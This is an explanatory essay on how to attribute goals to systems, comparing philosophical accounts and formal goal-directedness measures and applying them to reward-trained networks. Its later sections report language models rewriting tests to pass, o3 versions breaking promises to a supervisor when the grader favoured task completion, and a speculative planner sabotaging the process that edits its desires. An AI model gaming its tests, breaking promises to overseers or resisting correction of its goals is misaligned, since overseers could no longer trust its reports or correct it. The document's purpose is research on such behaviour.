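Davidson thought this kind of indeterminacy was harmless. He compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which describe the same temperature with different numbers. Dennett rejects the comparison because the two scales never lead to different predictions about the weather, whereas Jones and Brown disagree about what Ella will do.

He admits that a closer look at Ella just before her death would have favoured Brown, but says that anyone who looked at such details would have switched from the intentional stance to the design or physical stance. This is not convincing, because whether Ella wanted to die that evening doesn't seem to depend on how well Brown's account predicts what she orders in restaurants. Even if no single account of her whole character is correct, there may be a fact about this one desire, and evidence about her brain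 could help settle it.

Dennett thinks such cases will hardly ever matter in practice for human beings. He borrows an analogy from the computer scientist John McCarthy, who observed that a long coded message is much less likely than a short one to have two unrelated solutions. Similarly, the more a person does, the harder it is to find two very different interpretations of their behavior that both work.

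Some wants are indefinite for a more ordinary reason. In one of Dennett's jokes, a customer asks for baked beans and the waiter asks how many. The customer never wanted a particular number. If he had to name one, he might then want exactly that many, and naming it would have created a more precise desire than the one he began with.

### Three accounts compared

| Account | "It wants G" is true if | When there may be no definite answer |
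|---|---|---|
| As-if design | Its structure is as though designed to achieve G | Two goals fit the structure equally well |
| Intentional stance | We can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent that has G as a goal | Two sets of beliefs and desires predict equally well |
| Teleosemantics | It has a state whose function is to bring about G | The history of selection or learning does not determine the function |

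The accounts can disagree about the robot that guards the sleeper. Suppose that in 2200 another robot persuades it to abandon its mission and use its fuel to dig a canal. Its refrigeration system and most of its other parts still make sense only as ways of keeping someone alive until 2401, so the as-if design criterion implies that it wants to protect the sleeper. From the intentional stance, we would predict its behaviour much better by supposing it wants to dig the canal. A teleosemanticist could also say that it wants to dig the canal, because on Millikan's theory a new desire can get its function from the mechanism that produced it, even if the engineers who built that mechanism would have strongly objected to the desire.

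## Measuring how well a goal explains behaviour

We need some mathematics to say how much better the goal of digging a canal predicts the robot's behaviour than the goal of protecting the sleeper does. Since 2018, researchers, many of them at the AI company DeepMind, have proposed several formal tests of whether a system has a goal, or of how strongly it is directed towards one.

### Agent or device

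*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two explanations of a system's recorded inputs and actions. One treats the system as a device, which responds to its inputs according to a fixed rule. The other treats it as an agent, which picks the actions that best serve a goal, apart from occasional mistakes. The four-step method requires a list of possible rules, a list of possible goals, and a model of the system's surroundings for working out the best action for each goal.

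1. Give "agent" and "device" a probability of one half each, and divide each half among the goals or rules on its list.
2. Work out how probable each goal and each rule makes the actions that the system took.
3. Add up these probabilities for all the goals, weighting each by its share, and do the same for the rules.
4. Divide the total for the goals by the sum of the two totals. By Bayes' rule, this is the probability that the system is an agent.

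Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a grid that contained walls and four coloured balloons. Each device chose its move based only on its last move and the square in front of it. That makes 24 situations with four possible moves in each, which allows about 280 trillion rules. There were only four goals, one for each balloon.

| What the triangle did | Verdict | Odds |
|---|---|---|
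| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Went straight to a balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| Made 100 random moves | Device | About 12 to 1 |

Neither list explains the random moves well, and the device wins only because the method has to choose one or the other.

The verdict also depends on what is on the lists. In another run, the triangle turned whenever it met a wall, and the method firmly classified it as a device. One might say that the triangle wanted to avoid walls, but the method could not have found that goal because the list contained only balloons. In a further run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. A device explains this path better if an agent has to keep the same goal throughout. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals occasionally,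 an agent explained the same path far better.

In the general version of the method, each extra bit needed to write down a rule or goal halves its prior probability. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat when the room is cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally short. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo contains a network that can play well without looking ahead. Its rule for reacting to the board is a huge list of numbers, while the goal of winning at Go is short, so there is a strong case for describing this network in terms of goals.

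The general version has a problem when computing power is unlimited. A device could consist of a planning program with a goal written into it, so describing an agent as a device adds at most the length of the planning program to the description. Evidence for agency can therefore never exceed a fixed amount. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising devices for computing time as well as length. But agents' planning then goes unpenalised, and everything may start to look like an agent, so they also suggest doubling the penalty for the length of a goal. Doubling is only one possible correction, and a different one could change the verdict in close cases.

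### Scoring choices against chance

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) score a system by how much better a goal predicts its choices than random guessing does, instead of classifying it as an agent or a device. To calculate the score, researchers need a candidate goal, the system's choices, and the ability to try other ways of choosing in the same environment.

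We can't predict a system's behaviour from a goal without also saying how good the system is at reaching it. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every possible rate of success. For each rate, they take the most random way of choosing that achieves it, so as not to assume anything else about the system. They then keep the one that best predicts the system's actual choices.

Suppose a mouse has cheese on its left or its right, and goes towards it with probability p. A cheese-seeker with success rate q would go towards it with probability q. The average logarithm of the probability that this model gives to the mouse's choices is p log₂ q + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − q), which is highest when q equals p. Random guessing always gives log₂ ½, or −1. Subtracting this gives the score in bits:

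score = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

This is 1 minus the entropy of p, a measure of how unpredictable the choice is.

| Probability of going towards the cheese | Score in bits |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.03 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 1 |

MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms for the 0.8 case and get 0.19, which equals 0.28 bits. Scores add up over independent choices, so twenty choices at 0.9 come to about 10.6 bits, which typically favours the cheese-seeking model over random movement by a factor of about 1,600.

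A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 1 bit, because this is just as unlikely to happen by accident as always going towards it. The paper suggests giving such scores a minus sign if we want to tell the two mice apart.

If nothing a system does can affect whether a goal is achieved, the score for that goal is zero. Hobbes would therefore score zero for the goal of squaring the circle, which is impossible. MacDermott and colleagues warn that a lack of evidence for goal-directedness does not show that it is absent.

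They also tested the score on a windy grid with a cliff along one edge. As they enlarged the target from one square to four, the score of the best strategy fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence of a goal. When they used a neural network to search for the goal that best explained the strategy, the score stayed between about 32 and 35. Although they had calculated the strategy for the full target, it always led to the nearest part, so a goal covering only those squares explained it better.

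The score also depends on the kind of mistakes a system makes. A strategy that was optimal except for random moves about one time in ten scored only 2.4 for the goal it was built to serve, probably because random moves near a cliff are sometimes disastrous, and in the model of a goal-seeker, disastrous mistakes are much rarer than harmless ones. A patient whose hand shakes more as the glass nears his mouth might get a low score for the same reason.

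MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an action affects a distant result only by way of a nearer one, the score for the nearer result is at least as high as the score for the distant one. So if a frog's snapping at a fly leads to descendants only by way of food, the score for food can't be lower than the score for descendants. This lets researchers find evidence of a long-term goal without waiting years. But it also means that the score cannot show that an animal wants the distant result and cares about the nearer one only as a means.

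### Reading beliefs into a machine

Both of these methods look only at behaviour. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, start instead from a full description of a machine's internal states and of how inputs change them. They add a problem for the machine to solve, which includes some hidden facts, a set of actions and a reward for each result. The method gives a yes or no answer. We can interpret the machine as solving the problem if three conditions hold:

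- Each internal state can stand for a set of probabilities about the hidden facts.
- When an input arrives, the machine moves to a state that stands for the probabilities required by Bayes' rule.
- In every state, the machine takes the action that is best according to those probabilities.

In their example, the machine's state is a number between 0 and 1, which we read as the probability that the hidden world is in condition 1 rather than condition 2. If the number is 0.5, the machine takes action 2, after which the world will be in condition 1 with probability 0.45. Input 1 arrives 90 per cent of the time in condition 1 and 40 per cent of the time in condition 2. If input 1 arrives, Bayes' rule gives a new probability of 0.45 × 0.9 ÷ (0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.4), which is 0.648. The machine's own rule also changes its state to 0.648. The machine takes action 1 only when the number is below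 0.1188, which is the best policy for the rewards in the example.

The beliefs have to be consistent but not true. The machine would still meet all the conditions if it were connected to nothing and its inputs came from coin flips. So the method can attribute to the machine a goal about a world that exists only in the interpretation. This is the opposite of Steiner's view that we can't tell what a thermostat's goal is until we know what its switch controls.

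The method also requires applying Bayes' rule exactly, which no animal is likely to do. Biehl and Virgo say they chose their assumptions for precision rather than biological realism.

Later work again leaves out internal states. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, Simon McGregor, timorl and Nathaniel Virgo attribute beliefs and a goal to a system if its behaviour is the best way to achieve the goal at least once. Its companion, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), supplies the mathematics. They found that such a system should not always update its beliefs in the ordinary way. For example, someone might send an urgent message that has a 90 per cent chance of arriving. If it has arrived, nothing she does now matters, so she should act as if it had not. An observer who saw only her behaviour could think she believed the message was lost.

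### Goals that fit any behaviour

McGregor, timorl and Virgo also prove that every deterministic behaviour is the single best behaviour for some goal in some environment. We can always invent an environment where any departure from that behaviour makes success permanently impossible. A rock, for example, would be doing the right thing if it believed that moving once would ruin everything. So we learn nothing about a system from the fact that some goal fits its behaviour.

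The methods deal with such trivial goals differently. In Orseau and colleagues' general version, a trivial goal, such as having a rock's exact shape, gains nothing because it takes as many bits to write down as the thing it is supposed to explain. In their grid experiment, the short list of balloons excluded trivial goals from the start.

MacDermott and colleagues allow researchers to leave a system's own actions out of the candidate goals, because otherwise any deterministic system gets the highest possible score for the goal of doing what it does. But trivial goals can still fit perfectly if something in the environment records the actions. If the mouse walks through snow, for example, the goal of leaving exactly those footprints fits its route perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues mention penalising complicated goals as an alternative.

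Biehl and Virgo's conditions contain no such safeguard, since they apply to one interpretation at a time and give no basis for preferring one over another. McGregor, timorl and Virgo admit that their framework cannot rank interpretations either. They suspect that a solution will have to account for the limits on a system's memory and reasoning.

### Changing what an action does

An experiment can also expose a trivial goal. A mouse that wanted only to turn right would keep turning right wherever the cheese was. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would act differently if their actions affected the world differently.

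Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right nine times in ten, but there is ice on the floor, and a quarter of the time the mouse slips the opposite way. Trying to go right gets it the cheese 70 per cent of the time, and trying to go left only 30 per cent. Suppose the experimenters make the mouse slip the opposite way three-quarters of the time. If it wants cheese and has enough trials to learn about the ice, it will start trying to go left.

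The experimenters can then test whether the mouse values its final position in itself by handing out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse stops adjusting to the ice, its position mattered only as a way to get cheese. This test separates a means from an end, which MacDermott and colleagues' score cannot do.

The method starts with a list of variables and the results of experiments that change how they affect one another. It produces a diagram showing which variables are decisions, which are goals and which agent each belongs to. Kenton and colleagues prove that the diagram is correct under certain assumptions, including that agents respond optimally to every change. Without these assumptions, the diagram can be wrong. If a human and a robot share a goal, the method merges them into one agent. If the researchers leave the cheese off the list, it misidentifies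 the mouse's goal as being in a certain square.

MacDermott and colleagues object that someone also has to decide which variables describe lasting conditions, such as the ice, and which describe single events. Whether the same mouse counts as an agent can depend on how a researcher labels the variables. This is a fair criticism of the algorithm, but the experiment with the ice would work however the researcher labelled them.

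An ordinary thermostat fails this test, as it failed Nesov's. But its designers would have built it differently if it were meant to control a cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. Swampman passes the test on his own, although nothing designed him, because he would change his route if he heard that the coffee shop had moved.

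Kenton and colleagues test for a cause of behaviour by asking whether a system acts as it does because of what its actions lead to. Orseau and colleagues, and MacDermott and colleagues, test something closer to as-if design, which is whether behaviour looks as though a goal had guided it. Biehl and Virgo ask the same about a machine's internal workings. MacDermott and colleagues use a causal model, but only to establish what the system's choices affect.

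The difference matters when a system serves a goal by luck. Kenton and colleagues mention a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe, and say that Orseau and colleagues' method might wrongly call it an agent. That seems unlikely, because "stay where you are" is a very short rule for describing the rock as a device. A better example is a program that somebody wrote by hitting keys at random and that happens to play good chess. Its moves would be easier to predict from the goal of winning than from its code, but the program would not change its moves if the rules of chess changed.

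### The case against an objective measure

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard argue that neither behaviour nor internal states can provide an objective measure of goal-directedness. They first remove the cheese from MacDermott and colleagues' mouse example. Every route is then equally good for finding cheese, so random wandering looks the same as searching. In another case, they replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes.

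Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that the definition is too permissive, because it makes a system goal-directed towards anything outside its influence. But the score without cheese is zero, as they acknowledge, and it is also zero for the black hole if all that counts is being swallowed. Zero may even be too low, since a mouse that sniffs in every corner for missing cheese does want cheese. They think a method proposed by Tom Everitt and colleagues in 2025 might help with such cases. It first measures what a system can do, then compares its behaviour with the best that those abilities allow.

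Their argument about how finely to describe a goal is stronger. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese or just relief from hunger, and it may want to eat now or be willing to wait. Whatever goal we propose, we can add a further condition that the mouse's behaviour so far also meets. Experiments can rule out some of these goals, for instance by swapping one piece of cheese for another. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that behaviour can in principle identify an agent's goal, but only if researchers can observe everything and design new environments, and the agent pursues its goal perfectly in all of them. In practice, more than one goal will always remain possible. Still, we can know that a mouse does not want to get away from cheese even if we are unsure whether it wants cheddar or any cheese.

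Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice that compete for the same cheese. The best move for each depends on what the other will do, and one might walk away from the cheese as a bluff. The calculations soon become impossible as the number of decisions grows. This limits what researchers can measure, but it does not make goals less objective, just as a chess position has a correct result under perfect play whether or not anybody can calculate it.

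Some researchers look for goals inside a system instead. Rajcic and Søgaard report that Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera trained classifiers in 2024 to detect goal-directedness from a network's internal activity. Rajcic and Søgaard object that two systems can have the same goal but very different internal states. A goal may also depend partly on the system's surroundings. For example, a mouse might find cheese by looking for something yellow, without any internal state that stands for cheese in particular.

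To support this, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple sorting tasks. They then trained other classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned, and these did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about goals, because sorting points into two groups is hardly the pursuit of a goal. The weights must also contain some information about the task, since they determine how the network sorts. Running each network on examples from both tasks should usually reveal which one it had learned. The experiment shows that one way of reading weights failed, and they partly concede this when they say that the choice of classifier may be to blame.

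Kenton and colleagues find better support in biology. In 2024 Mohamady El-Gaby and colleagues found cells in mice that track how far the animal has progressed towards a goal, whatever the goal is. An animal might therefore pursue a goal without a separate internal state that represents it. That would be a problem for anyone searching for such a state, but Kenton and colleagues could still move a piece of cheese and see how a mouse responds.

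As an alternative, Rajcic and Søgaard propose simulating many agents together and watching for features such as persistence. This could reveal dangerous behaviour that nobody had thought to look for. But observers would still face the problem of describing goals, because they can't report that an agent persisted without saying what it persisted in doing.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) responds to the worry that a score shows only how well a model fits a system. It replies that the score at least makes the interpretation explicit, since it is always relative to stated candidate goals. A train's speed is also relative, to a frame of reference, and that does not make it subjective. But physicists know how to convert a speed from one frame to another, while there is no general rule for converting a score when researchers choose different variables. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can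 still be useful if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures only in suitable settings. For the mouse, that means reporting both the score for cheese and the goals it was compared with.

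## What a system trained by reward wants

A reward, in the technical sense, is only a number that the training procedure uses to change a network. The network itself may never receive it. So although researchers decide in advance which results will earn reward, they may still need measurements to know what the network wants.

### How reward changes a network

*Watch a Brain Learn* (Bhatia and Banerjee, 2026) explains the process with a simulated creature called a spark. It has four neurons, two for its eyes and two for its flippers. Three numbers describe its wiring: the strengths of the connections between neurons on the same side and of those that cross over, and its speed in the dark. To make the spark swim towards light, the training procedure repeats three steps.

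1. It changes the wiring slightly at random.
2. It lets the spark swim and scores the trial by how much light the spark meets.
3. If the trial went better than earlier ones, it shifts the wiring further in the direction of the change. If the trial went worse, it shifts the wiring the other way.

The spark's eyes respond to light, but nothing in the spark responds to the score.

Most tasks take many actions, and the procedure has to work out which of them deserve credit. One common method, Q-learning, estimates how much reward will follow each action in each situation. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, describes a network that learned to play Atari games in this way, with changes in the game score as its reward. After each action, the method calculates an error:

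error = R + γ × (best estimate in the new situation) − (estimate for the action just taken)

R is the reward just received, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The method then adjusts the estimate to correct part of the error.

Suppose picking up a key earns nothing, but using it to open a door earns 10 and ends the game. If γ is 0.9 and each correction removes half the error, the estimates develop like this:

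| After game | Estimate for picking up the key | Estimate for opening the door |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 8.75 |

The estimates approach 9 and 10. The network learns to pick up the key because of what the key makes possible, although picking it up never earned a reward.

### Three candidates for the goal

A trained network might want the reward signal, the result that its designers meant the reward to track, or whatever its learned behaviour pursues. These can differ. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) discusses two language models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained to write code. The models earned reward when their code passed automatic tests, and both learned to rewrite the tests. The reward signal was a number. People who write such tests want working code, but the models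 learned to make the tests pass by any available means.

A target state is a state of the world that an agent's actions aim at, such as a person eating an ice cream. A success metric is a quantity that measures how good a state is, such as the value a reward signal in the brain conveys when the person eats the ice cream. An agent usually acquires its target states through a process that improves its score on the metric, but a high score need not be one of those states.

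This is different from the distinction between ends and means. A mathematician who studies topology to prove a theorem has two target states, one a means to the other, and neither is the metric by which her brain learned to value proofs.

After training, a network may keep pursuing its target states without any common measure of value. An animal that never stops learning still needs such a measure, because it has to compare a familiar feeding place with an unexplored one that might be better. So reward can still have a role after it has shaped behaviour, even in an animal that never aims at reward as such.

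### Training as selection

On teleosemantic theories, a network's internal states could have content if training is a form of selection that gives them proper functions. Papineau counts learning as selection. Butlin follows Nicholas Shea, who argues that natural selection and learning from feedback both preserve features because of their effects and produce complex systems that reliably achieve results.

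Natural selection acts on a population whose members reproduce, whereas training alters a single network that has no offspring. But we can treat the network's possible answers as the population. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a formula for how a step of reward training changes the probability of an answer. Apart from random terms, the change is proportional to the answer's current probability times a measure of how much training favours it. Biologists use an equation of the same form, the replicator equation, to describe how a type's fitness affects its share of a population.

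*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows another tool from biology, the Price equation. If the trait in each possible answer stays fixed, then

change in the average level of the trait = Cov(w, s)

Here s is the amount of the trait in an answer, w is the factor by which training multiplies that answer's probability, and Cov is their covariance. Suppose 20 per cent of a model's answers contain an apology, and a training step multiplies the probability of each of those answers by 1.2. The covariance is 0.2 × 1.2 − 0.2, or 0.04, so the share of answers with an apology rises to 24 per cent.

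The equation gives the same result whether the grader rewards apologies themselves or careful answers that happen to contain them. In the paper's toy model, the trait can follow different courses depending on which answers have it, even when reward follows exactly the same course. Teleosemanticists face this problem with the heart, whose thumping spread along with its pumping. A trait that becomes common in training may therefore have no function. To test whether the apologies have one, one could remove them from careful answers and see whether the grades fall.

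Rewriting the tests clearly had a function in Redwood's models. Training preserved this behaviour because it made the tests pass, and never rewarded it for making code work. Papineau holds that thirst is for water, even though every trait that natural selection favoured helped organisms leave descendants. By the same reasoning, the models' behaviour was for passing the tests, although one could also say that its function was to raise the reward, since every behaviour that training preserved did that.

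Designers also select networks when they decide which ones to keep. If a company kept a network because it seemed to write working code, then writing working code would be the network's function as a product, just as keeping a room warm is a thermostat's. Teleosemantics can therefore give one network two conflicting functions, one from training and one from its designers. Selection in training seems a better indication of what the network wants, because it shaped the states that guide the network's behaviour.

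### Why Butlin thinks reward produces agents

Natural selection gave the liver a function, but the liver wants nothing, so selection alone does not produce wants. Butlin argues that reinforcement learning (training by reward) gives systems goals, while supervised learning (training on examples with the correct answers) gives them only functions.

Butlin starts from Dretske's theory of action, which requires an animal to learn to respond to some feature of its surroundings because an internal state indicates that feature. He objects that AlexNet, a network that sorts images into 1,000 categories, meets this requirement but doesn't seem to pursue anything. During training, AlexNet labels an image, and the training procedure compares that label with the correct one and adjusts the network slightly to make the correct label more likely. Some pattern of activity in the network comes to indicate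 pandas, and training connects that pattern to the label "panda" because it indicates pandas.

AlexNet's label for one image has no effect on which image comes next, and its training takes no account of what follows an answer. A game-playing network's moves do affect what it sees next, and its training gives them credit for the rewards they lead to. Butlin therefore proposes that something is an agent, and has goals, if and only if:

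- it has come, at least partly by learning, to give certain outputs in response to certain inputs; and
- the process that brought this about is influenced by how outputs affect later inputs, and functions to promote a particular kind of feedback over a whole episode.

| System | Agent? | Butlin's reason |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | No | Its training takes no account of what follows an answer |
| Atari player trained by reward | Yes | It learned moves that lead to later rewards |
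| Program that learns which slot machine pays best | Generally not | Its choices never change the situation it faces |
| Planner with a complete model from its programmer | No | It did not learn |
| Network trained on examples to imitate the Atari player | No | Its own training was insensitive to later rewards |

It is hard to accept that the planner is not an agent, because a program that finds another route when a road is closed chooses its actions for their results, even if a programmer supplied the map. Learning seems to matter more to where a system's goals came from than to whether it has any. Butlin accepts a similar consequence of his account, that Swampman would not be an agent when he first appeared.

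Butlin holds that a reinforcement learner's outputs are correct because of how they contribute to reward. He says that his account does not describe what it is for a person to have a goal in mind, or for an animal to act towards a goal rather than from habit. His "goal" is closer to a success metric, a standard for judging the system's actions. He can therefore say that a network acted badly when it missed a reward without saying that it wanted the reward.

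### Copies, imitations and further training

Engineers often stop training a network once it performs well enough. On Butlin's account, the network remains an agent, because its actions still result from the right kind of learning. He adds that his claims are about particular implementations of algorithms, not algorithms in the abstract. If a company copies a network's weights to a thousand machines, this raises the question of whether the copies are agents too, since nobody has trained them.

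It would be strange if the original wanted something and an exact copy didn't. Someone who thinks that what a system wants depends on its history can reply that the copy's weights have their values because of the original's training. But that reply makes it harder to deny that the imitator wants something too. Butlin says that later rewards explain what the imitator does only through the examples it learned from. They likewise explain what a copy does only through the file it came from, and copying a file is no more sensitive to reward than learning from examples is.

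He could reply that a copy preserves the mechanism that reward shaped, while an imitator may build a different mechanism that gives the same outputs. This fits Millikan's theory, on which a thing can inherit a function by being a reproduction of things that performed it. The reply is a good reason to distinguish the two when asking what their parts are for, but a weaker reason to say that only the copy wants anything, especially if both respond equally well to new obstacles.

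Further training can change a function within the same network. The Atari player lost its ability to play one game when engineers trained it on another. Suppose some of its connections detected a ball in the first game, and further training preserved them because the second game also has a ball. They still have the function of detecting balls, but now because of more recent training. If they survive only because the second round of training never affected them, they are more like the eyes of a fish whose ancestors moved into dark caves. Butlin thinks that systems become agents gradually, as learning comes to explain more of what they do. One goal should also replace another gradually, so there need not be a particular training step at which the network stopped wanting to win the first game.

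### A planner and its reward signal

If any system aims at its reward signal, it should be one that predicts rewards and plans accordingly. Steven Byrnes, in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, considers a system that learns a model of itself and the world, learns from experience to predict reward, and chooses the plans it predicts will bring the most. Because the system observes only the rewards it receives, it can't check what the reward function would give in imagined cases.

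Byrnes compares a system trained by reward to an agent with desires and a "little demon" that edits them. The agent's desires attach to things in her model of the world. Whenever the value she gives something differs from the reward, the demon corrects it. If she gives an event 10 points and the reward is −5, the demon lowers the value of whatever she was thinking about. The demon does not understand the world or what her desires mean. The agent and demon together maximize reward, but the agent, who does all the planning, might want food or friendship.

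She could also come to want the reward signal if she was thinking about it when an unexpected reward arrived. Acting directly on the signal is called wireheading, by analogy with stimulating the brain's pleasure centres through a wire. Byrnes distinguishes a weak drive to wirehead, in which the agent wants more reward if other things are equal, from a strong one, in which she wants only reward. He expects the drive to be weak if it appears at all, because other things will also have received credit for rewards.

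He gives several reasons why the reward signal might receive little credit. Credit may go mainly to what comes slightly before a surprise, whereas the reward signal arrives at the same time as the surprise. Learning may also favour simple sensory features over abstract ideas. Most importantly, whatever predicts a reward first tends to keep the credit. A child learns that candy predicts certain rewards, and learns years later that certain brain signals predict them too. By then the rewards are no longer a surprise, so the brain signals get no credit, and the adult craves candy instead.

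Whether a planner that understood its own machinery would set its reward by hand depends on how it makes predictions. If it calculates what the reward register will read after each plan, it will predict an enormous reward from tampering and do it, like a thermostat that warms its own sensor. In Byrnes's system, the predictions come from values that past rewards attached to familiar things, so tampering has no such value until the system has tried it or something like it. His conclusion that planners generally do not aim at reward is therefore most secure for a system that has never had the chance to tamper. A system that explores widely might try tampering, and the resulting reward would then make it attractive.

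A planner that knew about the demon might also try to stop it. Byrnes wouldn't mind if his brain changed his favourite ice cream from chocolate to strawberry, but he would mind very much if it gradually stopped him loving his children. He expects a planner to sabotage the demon by default, to protect what it already wants. A planner that wanted only reward would have no such reason to protect anything else.

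### Desire as reward

Arpaly and Schroeder's reward theory of desire gives reward a more central place. They define a reward as whatever triggers a particular kind of learning, and they hold that anything people desire for its own sake is a reward in this sense. According to Pober, the brain does this learning through a reward system, which continually compares the reward it receives with the reward it expected and uses the difference to strengthen or weaken the values it attaches to things.

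In their example, an inexperienced dancer called Juan steps back at the right moment and his partner smiles. According to the theory, if his brain responds with a positive learning signal, he wanted the smile, or more likely the approval it expressed. The signal makes approval something he wants, but despite its name, the theory doesn't imply that he wants the signal itself.

Pober gives the example of Marge, who has never eaten frog legs and is disgusted by the thought of them. She tries them to avoid upsetting her host and loves them. If her reward system was already set to respond to that taste, Arpaly and Schroeder's theory seems to imply that she wanted it before she took a bite. Pober's revision, which identifies desires with expected rewards, implies that she began to want it only once she had learned to expect something good, which is much closer to what we would ordinarily say.

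The two versions also differ about artificial networks. In an animal, the reward system is part of the brain, but the rule that scores the spark's swimming belongs to the training program. On the original theory, the spark and the program together may want light, but after training the spark alone wants nothing. A network trained by Q-learning keeps its predictions of reward when training ends, so on Pober's version it could still have desires.

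### The coin at the end of the level

In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues published experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player crosses obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agents learned to get there. When the experimenters put the coin elsewhere, the agents still ran to the end. They crossed the obstacles as well as before, so they had not lost their ability to play.

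| Account | What the agent wants | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| As-if design | The coin or the end | An engineer who knew where the coins were might build the same agent for either |
| Steering | The end | It gets round obstacles to reach the end but does not adjust to a moved coin |
| Intentional stance | The end | This predicts its behaviour wherever the coin is |
| Teleosemantics | The coin, on a consumer-based theory | Running right earned reward only when it led to the coin |
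| Butlin | More reward, as a standard of success | Training selected actions that led to reward |
| Desire as reward | The coin on the original theory, the end on Pober's | Touching the coin triggered learning, but the agent probably came to expect reward at the end |

A teleosemanticist could also say that the agent wants to reach the end. In Papineau's terms, the specific function of its steering might be to reach the end, even though reaching the end mattered only because of the coin.

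The agent resembles Pietroski's kimu, which climb towards red light and so happen to avoid predators. The coin explains why the agent runs right, but the agent does nothing to get the coin when it isn't at the end. It seems better to say that the agent wants to reach the end and that its designers wanted it to want the coin.

A further test would be to make the only route to the end double back to the left. An agent that wants to reach the end should take that route, while one that has learned only to move right should get stuck.

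It is harder to test whether an agent wants the reward itself. Suppose the experimenters put the coin at the left, leave the end where it is, and give the reward for pulling a lever in the middle. An agent that wanted the coin would go left, one that wanted the end would go right, and one that wanted reward would pull the lever if it knew what the lever did. The original agents had never encountered a lever, so ignoring it wouldn't show that they didn't want reward. They would first need some experience with it, but if they got that experience through further training, the reward might give them a new desire to pull levers rather than reveal an old desire for reward.

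Another experiment shows how the apparent goal can change during training while the reward rule stays the same. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes an agent that learned to find cheese in a grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of games and could be anywhere in the grid in the others. At first the agent moved up and left with equal probability. In the second phase it headed firmly for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if it could. It went straight to the cheese only in the third phase. An observer who stopped training in the second phase might have concluded that the agent wanted the corner.

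### What the grader wants and what the user wants

Language models are easier to study than CoinRun agents in this respect, because researchers can change the models' beliefs about what earns reward without rewarding them for anything new. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, used this to measure reward-seeking. They define it as the degree to which a model represents its grader, the automated process that scores its work, and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

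They studied four versions of OpenAI's model o3, saved at successive points in a training run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. To change a version's beliefs, they trained it further on invented articles, memos and other documents, about 4,600 for each belief. The documents described what various parties preferred but never showed a model acting on those preferences. Stating the belief in the prompt would have been simpler, but the model might have disbelieved it or realized it was being tested.

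The researchers taught each copy of a version that two parties preferred opposite styles of code. One copy learned, for example, that the grader preferred one style and users the other, and another copy learned the reverse. A model that learned only the grader's preference might have adopted that style to please users, assuming that they liked it too. The parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, invented European laws. The researchers made 36 copies of each version, one for each combination of six pairs of parties, three features of coding style and two directions.

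Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against each of the other three parties. Their choices between those three changed comparatively little, so they had not just become more responsive to the documents in general. The size of the increase varied between tests and was uncertain on some.

A second experiment concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then either keep its promise or break it to complete a task. In one condition, the documents said that the grader rewarded completing tasks and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, they said the reverse.

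| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The odds of breaking the promise were about twice as high in the first condition as in the second for the early version, and nearly 70 times as high for the late version.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three copies of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. The method usually identified the right party, but the user-pleasing model leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. They also checked the method on Redwood's models, which had learned to rewrite tests. On one coding feature, the average shift in the grader's favour was 33 percentage points for ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the test-rewriting version.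 For another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift was 2 points for the ordinary version and 15 for the test-rewriting one.

The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The documents may also have changed more than the intended beliefs. A reward-seeker can also defeat the test by looking like a model that cares about users. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

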